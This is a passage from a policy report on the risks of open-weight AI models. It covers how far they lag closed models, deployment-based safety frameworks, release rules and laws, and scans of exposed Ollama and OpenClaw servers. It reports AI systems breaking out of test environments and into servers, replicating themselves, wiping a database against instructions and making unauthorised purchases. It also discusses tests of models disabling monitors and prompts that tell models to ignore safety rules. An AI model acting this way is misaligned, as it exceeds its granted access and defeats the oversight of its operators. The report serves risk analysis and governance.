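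Other estimates use different measures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) draws on METR's data on the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

| What the estimate compares | Source | Date in 2026 | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Raschka | December | About 3 months |
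| General capability | Epoch AI | May | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | September | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking | AISI | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Barry | October | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by roughly three to seven months, depending on the skill. The row on task length is probably the most relevant to an agent working unattended, though Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open technology, calculated that figure itself. The forum post cited an Epoch AI estimate in early 2025 of about a year, with a range of 5 to 22 months. AISI also found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, after being 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

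Closed models' lead over open ones may be somewhat longer than release dates and public benchmarks suggest. Laboratories run their models internally before selling access, so they may see a problem well before a model's public release. Open models also lag further behind on private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on those and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

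All these figures are about what models can do, and nobody has published a comparable lag for how they behave. AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other capabilities, let alone to tendencies. A weaker model with poorer safety training could start taking things it shouldn't before a stronger, more carefully trained one does, so this behavior might not appear first in a leading laboratory.

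When a laboratory sees a danger coming, a few months to prepare can be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyber attacks on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived with similar abilities about five months later. Fixing those flaws helps against both human attackers and an AI system that breaks into servers by itself.

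But that time is useful only after somebody notices the problem. Some of the Claude break-ins that Anthropic found in July dated from April. That delay of about three months is as long as the whole lead in Raschka's latest estimate.

### Four problems with waiting for a warning

The forum post gives four reasons to doubt that a warning would lead to action. Each can be at least partly checked against the events of 2026.

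The first reason is that laboratories might keep quiet. The post called Anthropic's disclosure commitments probably the strongest of any laboratory, but they covered only summaries about models it had already deployed. Both companies did disclose their July incidents, and OpenAI's disclosure included an unreleased model. This was a better outcome than the one the post warned about. But Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI took responsibility for it, and Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure.

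The post also argues that researchers have not agreed on what counts as a serious warning. The reactions in July support this. One advocacy group called the attack a "warning shot" and urged the government to act, while some experts told reporters that it was part of the trial and error of improving cyber capabilities and no cause for panic.

Even after a clear warning, some developers might keep publishing weights, and one is enough to make a dangerous model available to everyone. The post's main example was Meta, which has since become less committed to openness. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. Other developers have kept publishing weights, including those of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, which both came out months after the July incidents. Defenders of the laboratories-first view can reply that these models are weaker than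 the ones that escaped, and that the incidents did too little damage to justify a halt. That may be right, but they still need to say what level of capability or damage would justify a halt.

The last of the four reasons is that governments have made no commitment to step in. The post cited the resistance to SB-1047, a fairly modest California bill. In 2026, according to Mozilla, Washington considered banning open weights and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of advanced models have so far excluded open ones. The post adds that restrictions would have to be global and that a lead of less than a year is too short to negotiate them, and the lead has since shrunk. The post's author doesn't favour such restrictions today and expects enforcing them would require extreme surveillance.

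A commenter on the post argued that even a successful halt on new releases would not stop operators from bringing out new abilities in weights they already have. When Meta released the largest Llama 3 model in July 2024, nobody could cheaply turn it into a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. By February 2025, operators could do so by fine-tuning it on about 1,000 worked examples. If a dangerous ability appears in closed models next year, operators may be able to bring out the same ability in weights they downloaded this year.

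## The case for judging deployments instead of models

Worst-case tests and marginal-risk comparisons help to decide whether a developer should publish a model. Some researchers and software builders think this is the wrong decision to focus on. Weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and a hospital, a hobbyist and an attacker create very different risks with identical files. On this view, assessors should examine the running system, and whoever sets it up should be responsible for making it safe.

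The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that a model's set-up greatly affects its behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the models ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that the company uses in its products. EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026), a post in a personal newsletter, quotes OpenAI as finding that the tendency to break into infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the ChatGPT harness and system prompt. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, and "can" suggests a best case. But even a much smaller drop would be a large effect, given that the weights stay the same.

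The newsletter's author also offers a formula, which came out of a chat with an OpenAI model:

Operational risk ∝ (reasoning × tools × authority × connectivity × persistence × scale) / (containment × monitoring × policy enforcement)

The weights mainly determine the first term, and the rest depend on the system around them. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the formula is only a way of thinking. Multiplying the terms correctly reflects that a very capable model with no tools or connections can't do much by itself. Dividing by monitoring works less well because, taken literally, it makes any unmonitored copy infinitely dangerous, even one that only summarises recipes.

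### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version of this view in their work on how governments and companies can prepare for loss of control. They work at Apollo Research, the evaluation firm that later tested Inkling for scheming. They separate a model's intrinsic factors, its capabilities and propensities, from the extrinsic factors in its surroundings. Policymakers could not act on a framework built on the intrinsic factors today, they write, though it would be ideal.

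One reason is that experts disagree about which capabilities an AI system would need to cause loss of control, and about what each capability involves. For example, they disagree about whether a system must be able to replicate itself to survive and spread on its own. No one knows how much of a capability is too much, either. When the report came out, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind's was based on how far a model had sped up AI progress. Neither company defined its threshold in terms of losing control. If each capability has a separate threshold, a dangerous combination could also be missed because each ability falls below its own threshold.

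The framework therefore focuses on three extrinsic factors: affordances (what the system can reach), permissions (what it is authorised to do) and deployment context (the use case and the environment). An army might use one model to transcribe old documents and another to help select targets. The two share an environment, but only the targeting system is high-stakes.

A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would probably cause severe harm, and if complexity and lack of time would let the failure spread before anyone could respond. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes. They want whoever plans a deployment to work out how a failure could spread to connected systems, and to reject some uses outright, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

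For affordances, they recommend leaving out whatever the task doesn't need, considering every action the remaining ones make possible, and using permissions to narrow those actions. Permissions should follow the principle of least privilege, a rule from computer security that a program gets only the authorisations its task requires. The planner should also account for future systems that might persuade people to grant them more permissions. The planner has to repeat the review at intervals and whenever the risks change, for instance when a more capable model replaces the old one.

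One example is an assistant that manages somebody's email. It doesn't need internet access to answer messages, so the user should remove that access. It doesn't need to delete messages either, because archiving clears the inbox just as well and the user can undo it. If it has to check the calendar, it can see which hours are free without seeing what the appointments are.

This approach reduces the need to understand the model but doesn't remove it. To complete the framework's checklist, an operator has to consider which undesirable behaviours an affordance would unlock given the system's capabilities, and whether the system could manipulate its users. An operator who doesn't know what a model can do will struggle to list everything it might do with a terminal. Least privilege is more practical because the operator mostly needs to know the task.

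The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) uses nearly the same factors, which it calls criticality, access and permissions. Charlotte Stix, the first author of the Apollo report, also belongs to the safety report's writing group, so this is not independent support. But the safety report gives the factors a different role. In its account, loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. It gives the example that a system with access to cloud computing could create new resources or copy out model weights, while a customer service chatbot could not.

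If loss of control requires all three conditions, a restricted environment can prevent it even when nobody understands the model. This is the best argument for Apollo's approach. But the same reasoning supports withholding a dangerous model. With open weights, a developer decides once whether to publish, while restrictions on the environment have to hold in every deployment that could go badly wrong. Bengio and colleagues also warn that operators may face pressure to cut back on safeguards that add expense or delay.

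### Who should answer for what

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, applies similar reasoning to responsibility in *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay. He argues that people should answer for the choices they control. A developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A repository such as Hugging Face controls what it shows about a model's origin and which security checks it runs on the files. Whoever builds the model into a product controls the product's data, tools, approvals and logs, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it.

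Buytaert gives the example of a coding agent whose model generates a database command. The command runs only if the agent has permission to run it and the computer, network and database allow the access it needs. Unlike the model's developer, the people who configured these controls had a chance to prevent any harm from the command.

He once argued for a software regulator similar to the FDA, the US drug regulator. He now thinks drug approval is a poor template, because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. He prefers the way governments regulate cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, and drivers must pass a test. Bars need a licence to serve alcohol, and in many US states they can be liable if they serve a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

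Buytaert describes himself as firmly in the open-weights camp, and his principle suits developers who would rather not answer for what operators do. It's also sensible, because a rule aimed at somebody who can't change the outcome achieves little. Its weak point is the premise that people, not the model, decide what the model can access. People do decide what access an agent starts with, but in July OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and took access that nobody had given them. The principle still holds OpenAI responsible because it set up the environment, but an operator can be fully responsible for an agent and still fail to control it.

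### A coding agent on a company's own server

Suppose a small firm downloads Qwen3.6-27B to fix bugs in its online shop. It runs the model on its own server, in a harness with a terminal. The shop isn't on Apollo's list of high-stakes contexts, but a bad change could charge customers twice or send wrong orders to the delivery company. If the firm sold its software to a power company, it would have to review the context again.

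The table applies the framework to this agent.

| Part of the set-up | What a careful operator allows | What the restriction prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A copy of the shop's code in an isolated environment | Reading passwords, customer files or the model's own weights |
| Database | A test database with invented customers | Deleting or leaking real records |
| Network | An internal store of approved software packages | Sending data out, renting servers or contacting strangers |
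| Credentials | One key that works for a day and only for this code | Logging in to the firm's email, bank or cloud account |
| Publishing | The agent proposes changes and a programmer publishes them | Putting faulty or harmful code straight into the live shop |
| Administrator rights | None | Switching off the harness's limits |
| Run time | Two hours per task | Hundreds of retries overnight |
| Logs | Storage on a machine the agent can't reach | Erasing the record of a mistake |

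The operator has to enforce these limits outside the model. Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it not to change anything. It could not have done this if it had had access only to a test database. They also cite OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases, but it could still buy things without asking because it had a means of payment.

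Under these restrictions, the agent can't look up recent documentation online, and a programmer has to read every change. Stix and colleagues concede that such limits make a system less useful, and they expect economic pressure to loosen them over time. After three months of good fixes, the firm might well let the agent publish small ones itself.

Coding agents can also get around the framework in a way an email assistant can't, because the restrictions apply to the agent but not to the programs it writes. Once the programmer publishes a change, that code runs in the live shop and can access customer records that the agent couldn't. The deployment's safety then depends on how carefully one person reads code that is usually fine.

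### The operator who fills in no assessment

The firm in this example wants its agent to be safe, and Apollo's framework only works if someone is willing to apply it. The report doesn't discuss open-weight models. It describes permissions as something a system's developers enable, and leaves the deployer to decide which risks are acceptable. Once weights are downloaded, the original developer no longer sets any permissions. The deployer may be a hobbyist who doesn't know about the checklist, or an attacker who wants the agent to have everything on it.

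A few such operators could account for most of the danger. As an invented example, suppose that 95 of 100 operators adopt the framework and cut their risk by 90%, while five ignore it. If every operator starts with one unit of risk, the total falls from 100 to 14.5. But operators who ignore safety advice probably start out riskier. If each of the five starts with ten units, the total falls from 145 to 59.5, and those five account for 84% of what is left. That 59% reduction would still be well worth having, but it would be a poor guide to the risk from the worst deployments.

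Defenders of the deployment view can reply that the law, software makers and hosting companies can influence operators who would never fill in a checklist.

Liability gives operators a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that users who accept a provider's terms, including open-source terms, become responsible for safe use, except for serious bugs. The regulators in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) also want the deployer to be responsible instead of the model vendor. But practitioners in the same study say deployers struggle to oversee every agent and its decisions, so even a willing company may not manage it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that under current designs, responsibility for what agents do is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable. Statutory duties don't yet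 solve this problem, since *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU AI Act's rules for deployers address misuse only indirectly.

A lawsuit is also a weaker threat when the operator is unlikely to be caught. If an agent does $1 million of damage and the chance of anyone tracing it to the operator is 2%, the expected cost to a rich operator is $20,000. For a hobbyist with $50,000 in savings it is $1,000, because a court can't collect more than the hobbyist has. So liability deters established companies well, but it only weakly deters careless individuals and has almost no effect on attackers who already expect to break the law and hide.

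Default settings in harnesses are much better at reaching careless operators. The maker of a popular harness can ship it with a sandbox switched on, no access to saved passwords and a separate confirmation for payments, without needing to know who will use it. Many people will never change these settings.

Current products could enforce permissions better. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and examines five commercial agents. Formally specified policies and deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary code blocks a forbidden action whatever the model outputs, were common in the research but nearly absent from the commercial agents. Most of the products let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted, but this helps only attentive users. Default safeguards also don't stop people who are determined to remove them. An impatient hobbyist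 can set approvals to automatic, and an attacker can write a new harness.

Duties on hosts can reach some hostile or anonymous operators. Buytaert's bar analogy fits cloud companies well, though he doesn't extend it to them. A law could require a company that rents out powerful servers to check who is paying, and make it liable if it keeps serving a customer after credible complaints. The company would still have to notice the problem or hear about it from a victim. These duties would cover most people running GLM-5.3, because few can afford to buy the server it needs. They wouldn't cover someone running Qwen3.6-27B on a gaming PC, because there is no host.

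These measures do little about a hostile operator with their own hardware, or a careless one who has switched off the defaults at home. Buytaert accepts that release is effectively irreversible and makes an exception for catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or something comparable. He would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the model would make such harm much easier to cause than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had met that standard, though he thought one eventually would.

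This exception brings back the assessment of models before release, and with it the question of which set-up a government should assume.

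## What release frameworks and laws assume about deployment

Most rules now in use address only half of what to assume when anyone can run a model. Companies that publish weights tend to assume somebody will retrain the model for harm, but they say much less about the tools, money and permissions a copy will have once it is running. Zhang finds that even for human attackers, developers routinely leave their assumptions unstated or describe them inconsistently.

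### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The most detailed rules written specifically for open weights come from Concordia AI and Z.AI. In them, Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh four things before a release: the deployment environment (the setting a model runs in, including any oversight), the threat source (whoever or whatever could set off the harm), enabling capability (what the model can do without its safeguards), and societal resilience (how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it). They consider a release too risky when the first three together pose more risk than society can absorb.

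Developers reach this verdict by overall judgement, without testing each factor separately. The same model could pass one year and fail another, depending on whether software makers have fixed most known flaws. Tse and colleagues say the verdict depends on the resilience of "the receiving society". But published weights become available to every society on the same day, so a cautious developer would have to plan for the least prepared one.

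The framework requires developers to assess an open model's capabilities by "the upper envelope of what the weights make possible", meaning what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning. Developers may assess a closed model as they intend to run it, with refusals and monitoring in place. The framework also counts open models as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones.

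An assessor who applies these two rules carelessly will count the same danger twice. Suppose the limit for closed models is 60 points on a hacking test, and an open model scores 50 as released but 65 after hostile fine-tuning. The assessor could compare the 65 with the usual limit of 60, or the 50 with a limit lowered to 45. The model fails either way. Comparing the 65 with the 45 makes sense only if the lower limit allows for something that fine-tuning doesn't capture, such as an operator who gives the model a month, a payment card and no supervision. Tse and colleagues mention permissive environments as a reason for lower limits, but give no figure for the reduction.

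They are more specific about the people who might use a model. Ordinary users rely on published tricks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's.

The framework's definition of a threat source includes misaligned models, but all four of its tiers describe human actors. An assessor working through the tiers would place a hobbyist in the lowest one as a possible attacker. The assessor would never consider that the same hobbyist, by leaving an agent running overnight with accounts, automatic approvals and no supervision, gives it one of the more dangerous starting positions.

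Finally, the assessor puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, and in the red zone it suspends the release. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, only hosts, repositories and other outside parties can respond.

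In the companion framework for advanced AI in general, developers manage yellow-zone risks by checking who their users are, filtering inputs and outputs, and overseeing where the model runs. They can do none of this once the weights are public, so they can either keep a yellow-zone model restricted or delay its full release until the risk falls far enough.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.AI had tried a staged release three months before it published the framework. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Z.AI first gave access to selected security partners, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

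Z.AI says in its model card for GLM-5.3 that the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected. The model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting flaws, and all its gains over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model. But Axios reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

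eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. Wagner isn't a neutral observer, since his organisation wrote the framework with Z.AI and he commented on drafts, but the delay was a departure from releasing everything at once. The article also reports that Z.AI published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects.

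Two weeks may not have been long enough for a yellow-zone model to become green, which requires either a safer model or a better-defended world. Z.AI added safeguards against malicious requests, but Anthropic later got past them in tests most of the time, using simple techniques. If nobody had fixed any of the 2,436 flaws before the announcement, maintainers would have had to fix about 174 a day to finish before the weights came out.

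*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the companies' most capable hacking models. Z.AI could have made such a restriction permanent only by never publishing the weights.

The delay was also a poor test of how GLM-5.3 behaves unsupervised, because vetted security professionals evaluated it in controlled settings, which are very different from a hobbyist's home. A staged release could produce better evidence if some partners ran the agent on long, dull tasks with broad permissions, then read the logs.

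### Meta's tests for open and closed releases

Meta's rules matter for open weights again because the company resumed open releases in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports. Meta also plans to publish the weights of a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

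Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, sets different misuse tests for open and closed releases. For a closed release, Meta considers attackers who can only prompt the model. If Meta might publish the weights, it also considers attackers who can retrain the model, and it trains the model in the dangerous field to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. Meta tests agents with a harness built for the task and a generous token budget.

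A model's hacking risk counts as moderate or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of the simple puzzles in every category, with ten tries at each puzzle. Tse and colleagues lower this limit for open models, while Meta keeps it the same and does more to raise the model's score. Meta's approach is easier for outsiders to check if the company publishes how it trained the model before testing it.

Meta added loss of control to its framework in the April update. It thinks this is about equally likely in any type of deployment, including use inside the company. The break-ins of July 2026 support including internal use, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models at the time. But Meta reserves the term "loss of control" for cases where people cannot feasibly regain control, and whether they can depends heavily on where the model is running. A laboratory has a good chance of stopping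 a runaway agent on its own servers but can do little about a downloaded copy.

Meta concentrates on two ways people could lose control of a model. They could become unable to assess it before deployment, or unable to monitor it in operation. To test for the second, testers check whether a model can disable its monitors or hide its behaviour from them. The hobbyist's agent needs neither skill, because nobody is monitoring it. A model could pass these tests because it is bad at fooling monitors, and Meta could then release it to people who don't monitor it at all.

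Meta also sets limits on a model's tendencies once the model is capable enough. Its examples are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour in agents. These tests are designed to provoke bad behaviour, so a 50% score doesn't mean that half of ordinary tasks go wrong. The example limits are the same for hosted and downloadable models, although there is some misbehaviour that Meta could catch only when it hosts the model.

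One provision does account for the move from closed to open release, which Meta gives as an example of deploying a model with "more affordances". Meta promises to update the model's public risk report when this happens. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta rated loss of control as moderate or lower, but it could not rule out high risk in hacking or in chemical and biological weapons before adding safeguards. If Meta cannot rule out high risk in these areas for a model whose weights it wants to publish, it will need safeguards that still work after others retrain the model.

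### How self-replication stopped triggering safeguards

Stopping a model that can copy itself to new machines means finding and disabling every copy. Anthropic and OpenAI both once treated this ability as a reason for stronger safeguards. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) traces how that changed.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made autonomous replication a threshold for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed it from these thresholds altogether.

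*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post from October 2024, criticised the first of these changes. The original policy aimed at "containment", which meant preventing a model from copying out its own weights as well as preventing people from stealing them. The new policy covered only security. The post concedes that the original had not really required containment at ASL-3, so the company gave up less in practice than the wording suggests.

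Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why the company rewrote it. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also says it cannot specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, so it asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe. These are reasons for moving away from fixed triggers in general, but they don't explain removing replication in particular, and Anthropic's public list of changes (2026) doesn't mention it.

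Anthropic's current policy covers AI actors mainly through a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to systems "extensively used within major AI companies", which could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. The policy suggests four protections: restricting what the systems can do inside the company, monitoring them, showing that they cannot commit sabotage unnoticed, and showing that they are not inclined to. A developer that publishes weights can still provide the last two, but it cannot restrict or monitor copies that other people run.

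OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication and adaptation as a research category, which Air and colleagues say no longer delays a release. The company's reason was that research categories do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability meets those criteria only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible.

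OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes research categories as areas where the company is still developing threat models and ways to bring out the capability in tests. So the difficulty seems to have been specifying and measuring the danger. Four months later, OpenAI released gpt-oss under this framework. Meta uses nearly the same criteria, including the need for a scenario that testers can simulate, and also leaves replication among "emerging" risks that its thresholds don't yet cover.

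In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this reasoning is a mistake and that a company is doomed if it defends only against moves it can describe in detail, especially when the risk is autonomous replication. He has a point about AI actors, because operators will give a model tools and accounts that no tester thought of. OpenAI can reply that it needs some way to choose among imaginable risks, and that if a threshold is vague, developers will have little idea what to do when a model crosses it.

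The companies' position is defensible for a closed model, which would first have to get its weights off guarded servers. Stronger security against thieves should make this harder. The argument doesn't apply to open weights, which nobody is guarding. The complaint about measurement has also weakened, because in May 2026 Air and colleagues measured the whole process with open-weight models, from breaking into a server to starting a working copy on it.

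Other institutions still treat replication as a risk in its own right. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote the companion framework with Z.AI's partner Concordia AI, tests for it and keeps it as one of its main risk dimensions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a scenario in which a model faces repeated threats of termination. Seven of the 13 models in the report are open, including GLM-4.7 from Z.AI, whose own list of risks omits replication.

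### The European Code of Practice

European rules come closest to describing an AI system's starting position. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets out what developers of such models should do. According to Tse and colleagues, developers who publish these models under open licences must evaluate them, test them with attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

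The Code's Safety and Security chapter uses the usual definition of loss of control and names self-replication among the possible causes. Developers must consider loss of control alongside weapons, hacking and manipulation. They must also consider the model's affordances (such as access to tools, computing power and physical systems), how much human oversight it has, how they release it, and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. If the release strategy makes fine-tuning attacks possible, the safeguards must withstand them.

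The Code covers nearly everything in a starting position, but it doesn't specify what a developer should assume about each part. Two companies could both consider affordances and still run very different tests. One could list "access to tools" as a source of risk and then test the model with a terminal and a web browser, while the other could give it a bank account and a month to operate.

The Act can also make those who modify a model responsible. Tse and colleagues explain that a company or person becomes the model's "provider" once their changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, that would be about 700,000 hours on H100 chips. An operator who strips out refusals in a few dozen training steps,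 or changes only the harness, would be far below this threshold.

### California and New York

American state laws leave even more to the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue when it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", November 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that company frameworks were a foundation for both laws and the EU AI Act, so gaps in those frameworks can easily pass into the law. Zhang notes that governments have mostly enforced transparency and seldom prescribed technical measures.

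SB 53 covers AI as an actor. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The word "user" matters for open weights because it covers copies the developer doesn't control. But the law doesn't specify what tools or permissions the developer should assume users will grant the model.

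Reporting duties are also weaker for open weights. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. But a company that has published its weights may first hear of an incident from a victim or a newspaper, and may never hear of it if the victim can't tell which model was responsible.

Small models may fall outside these laws entirely. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 617 trillion tokens to reach the limit. Alibaba trained Qwen3-max, a far larger model, on 36 trillion. Qwen3.6-27B is almost certainly exempt, even though Air and colleagues got it to replicate and it runs on a gaming PC. Legislators set the limit high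 to spare small developers and harmless models. That is reasonable if harm depends mostly on capability, but less reasonable for AI actors, because the models that need the least hardware are also the easiest to run where nobody is watching.

### The rules side by side

The table compares what each document assumes about a model's starting position and whether it covers harm that the AI itself causes.

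| Document | Starting position it assumes | AI as actor or human misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework (Tse and colleagues) | Weights retrained by a well-resourced actor; tools, money and run time not specified | Mainly human misuse and accidents; loss of control only through the companion framework's limits |
| EU Code of Practice | No fixed set-up; developers must consider tools, computing power, oversight and release strategy | Both |
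| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (Anthropic) | Weights kept secure; for AI actors, heavy use inside AI companies, with monitoring | Both, but no threshold for self-replication |
| Preparedness Framework 2 (OpenAI) | Depends on the release; for gpt-oss, hostile retraining on a seven-figure budget, with simple harnesses | Mainly human misuse; tracks AI self-improvement but only researches replication |
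| Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (Meta) | For misuse of open weights, retraining and a good harness; for loss of control, a model with monitors to evade | Both, but no threshold for self-replication |
| California's SB 53 | Left to the developer | Both, for models above the computing limit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Left to the developer | Depends largely on the developer's own framework |

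## How open-weight models are run in practice

Developers and legislators wrote these rules without reliable figures on how operators set up the models they download. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 forum post, predicts that many operators of powerful open models "will likely put few or no control-related defenses in place". The prediction is plausible, but the post offers no measurements. An assessor would want to know whether one operator in ten or one in 100,000 is a hobbyist who leaves an agent running overnight.

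### Model servers open to the internet

The largest measurements come from scans for Ollama, a free program for running downloaded models. A standard installation accepts requests only from the computer it runs on and has no built-in password check. But Ollama's official package for Docker, a popular tool for installing server software, also accepts requests from other machines, and many tutorials explain how to change one setting so that a standard installation does the same. If no firewall blocks them, anyone on the internet can use the server's models, delete them or download new ones to it.

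In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for these servers every day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026 by trying Ollama's default port at every public IPv4 address. They asked each server that answered for its list of models and its version of Ollama, but sent no prompts. Over the year they found 152,137 addresses, of which 16,059 answered on the last day. About 26% answered on only one day, and 10% on 90 days or more.

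*Silent Brothers*, a study by security researchers at SentinelLABS and researchers at Censys, which maps the internet, counted 175,108 servers in 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. The large totals in both studies therefore include every server that responded even once, and may count one machine several times if its address changed.

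Many of these servers could not support a dangerous agent. By January 2026, about 6,400 addresses a day, roughly 40% of those that answered, listed a model with 135 million parameters, 1/200th the size of Qwen3.6-27B. Some of the servers may be decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. SentinelLABS found models of 8 to 14 billion parameters more often than any other size, on 26% of servers.

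The finding that seems most relevant to AI actors is that 48% of the servers in SentinelLABS's scan advertise support for tools. SentinelLABS treats this as a sign that the systems can run code and reach other software. But the advertised support only shows what the models support, and the scan didn't establish how many servers had a harness connected. It is therefore better to read the 48% as the share of servers whose models could become agents.

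The researchers also found at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, with standard "uncensored" instructions, which tell the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher, because the scan picked up only instructions visible from outside. It would have missed a model whose refusals somebody had removed from the weights.

Xu and colleagues came closer to measuring whether anyone maintains these servers. For each of five published security flaws in Ollama, they tracked the addresses running a version from before the fix. By the end of the study, at most 2.9% had upgraded, which suggests that few operators maintain a server once it works. That may be too pessimistic, because between 30% and 65% of the addresses had disappeared from the scan, and some of their operators may have responded to a flaw by putting the server behind a firewall.

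### Counting OpenClaw agents

Ollama only serves models. OpenClaw is a harness, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and can connect to email, calendars and smart-home devices. In the last week of January 2026, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* tracked a rise from about 1,000 exposed copies to more than 21,000. Strangers could find these copies online, but most couldn't be used without a secret token.

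Other counts soon followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and Constantinescu's (2026) *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* report very different figures from the same security company, SecurityScorecard. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* describes a separate search for copies with a particular security flaw. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed scheme for classifying agents, repeats an estimate from other sources.

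| Program | Source | When | Exposed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Xu and colleagues | 13 February 2026 | 16,059 |
| Ollama | SentinelLABS | Total over 293 days | 175,108 |
| OpenClaw | Censys | 31 January 2026 | 21,639 |
| OpenClaw | Infosecurity Magazine | By 12 February 2026 | 40,214, at 28,663 addresses |
| OpenClaw | Constantinescu | 12 February 2026 | More than 135,000 |
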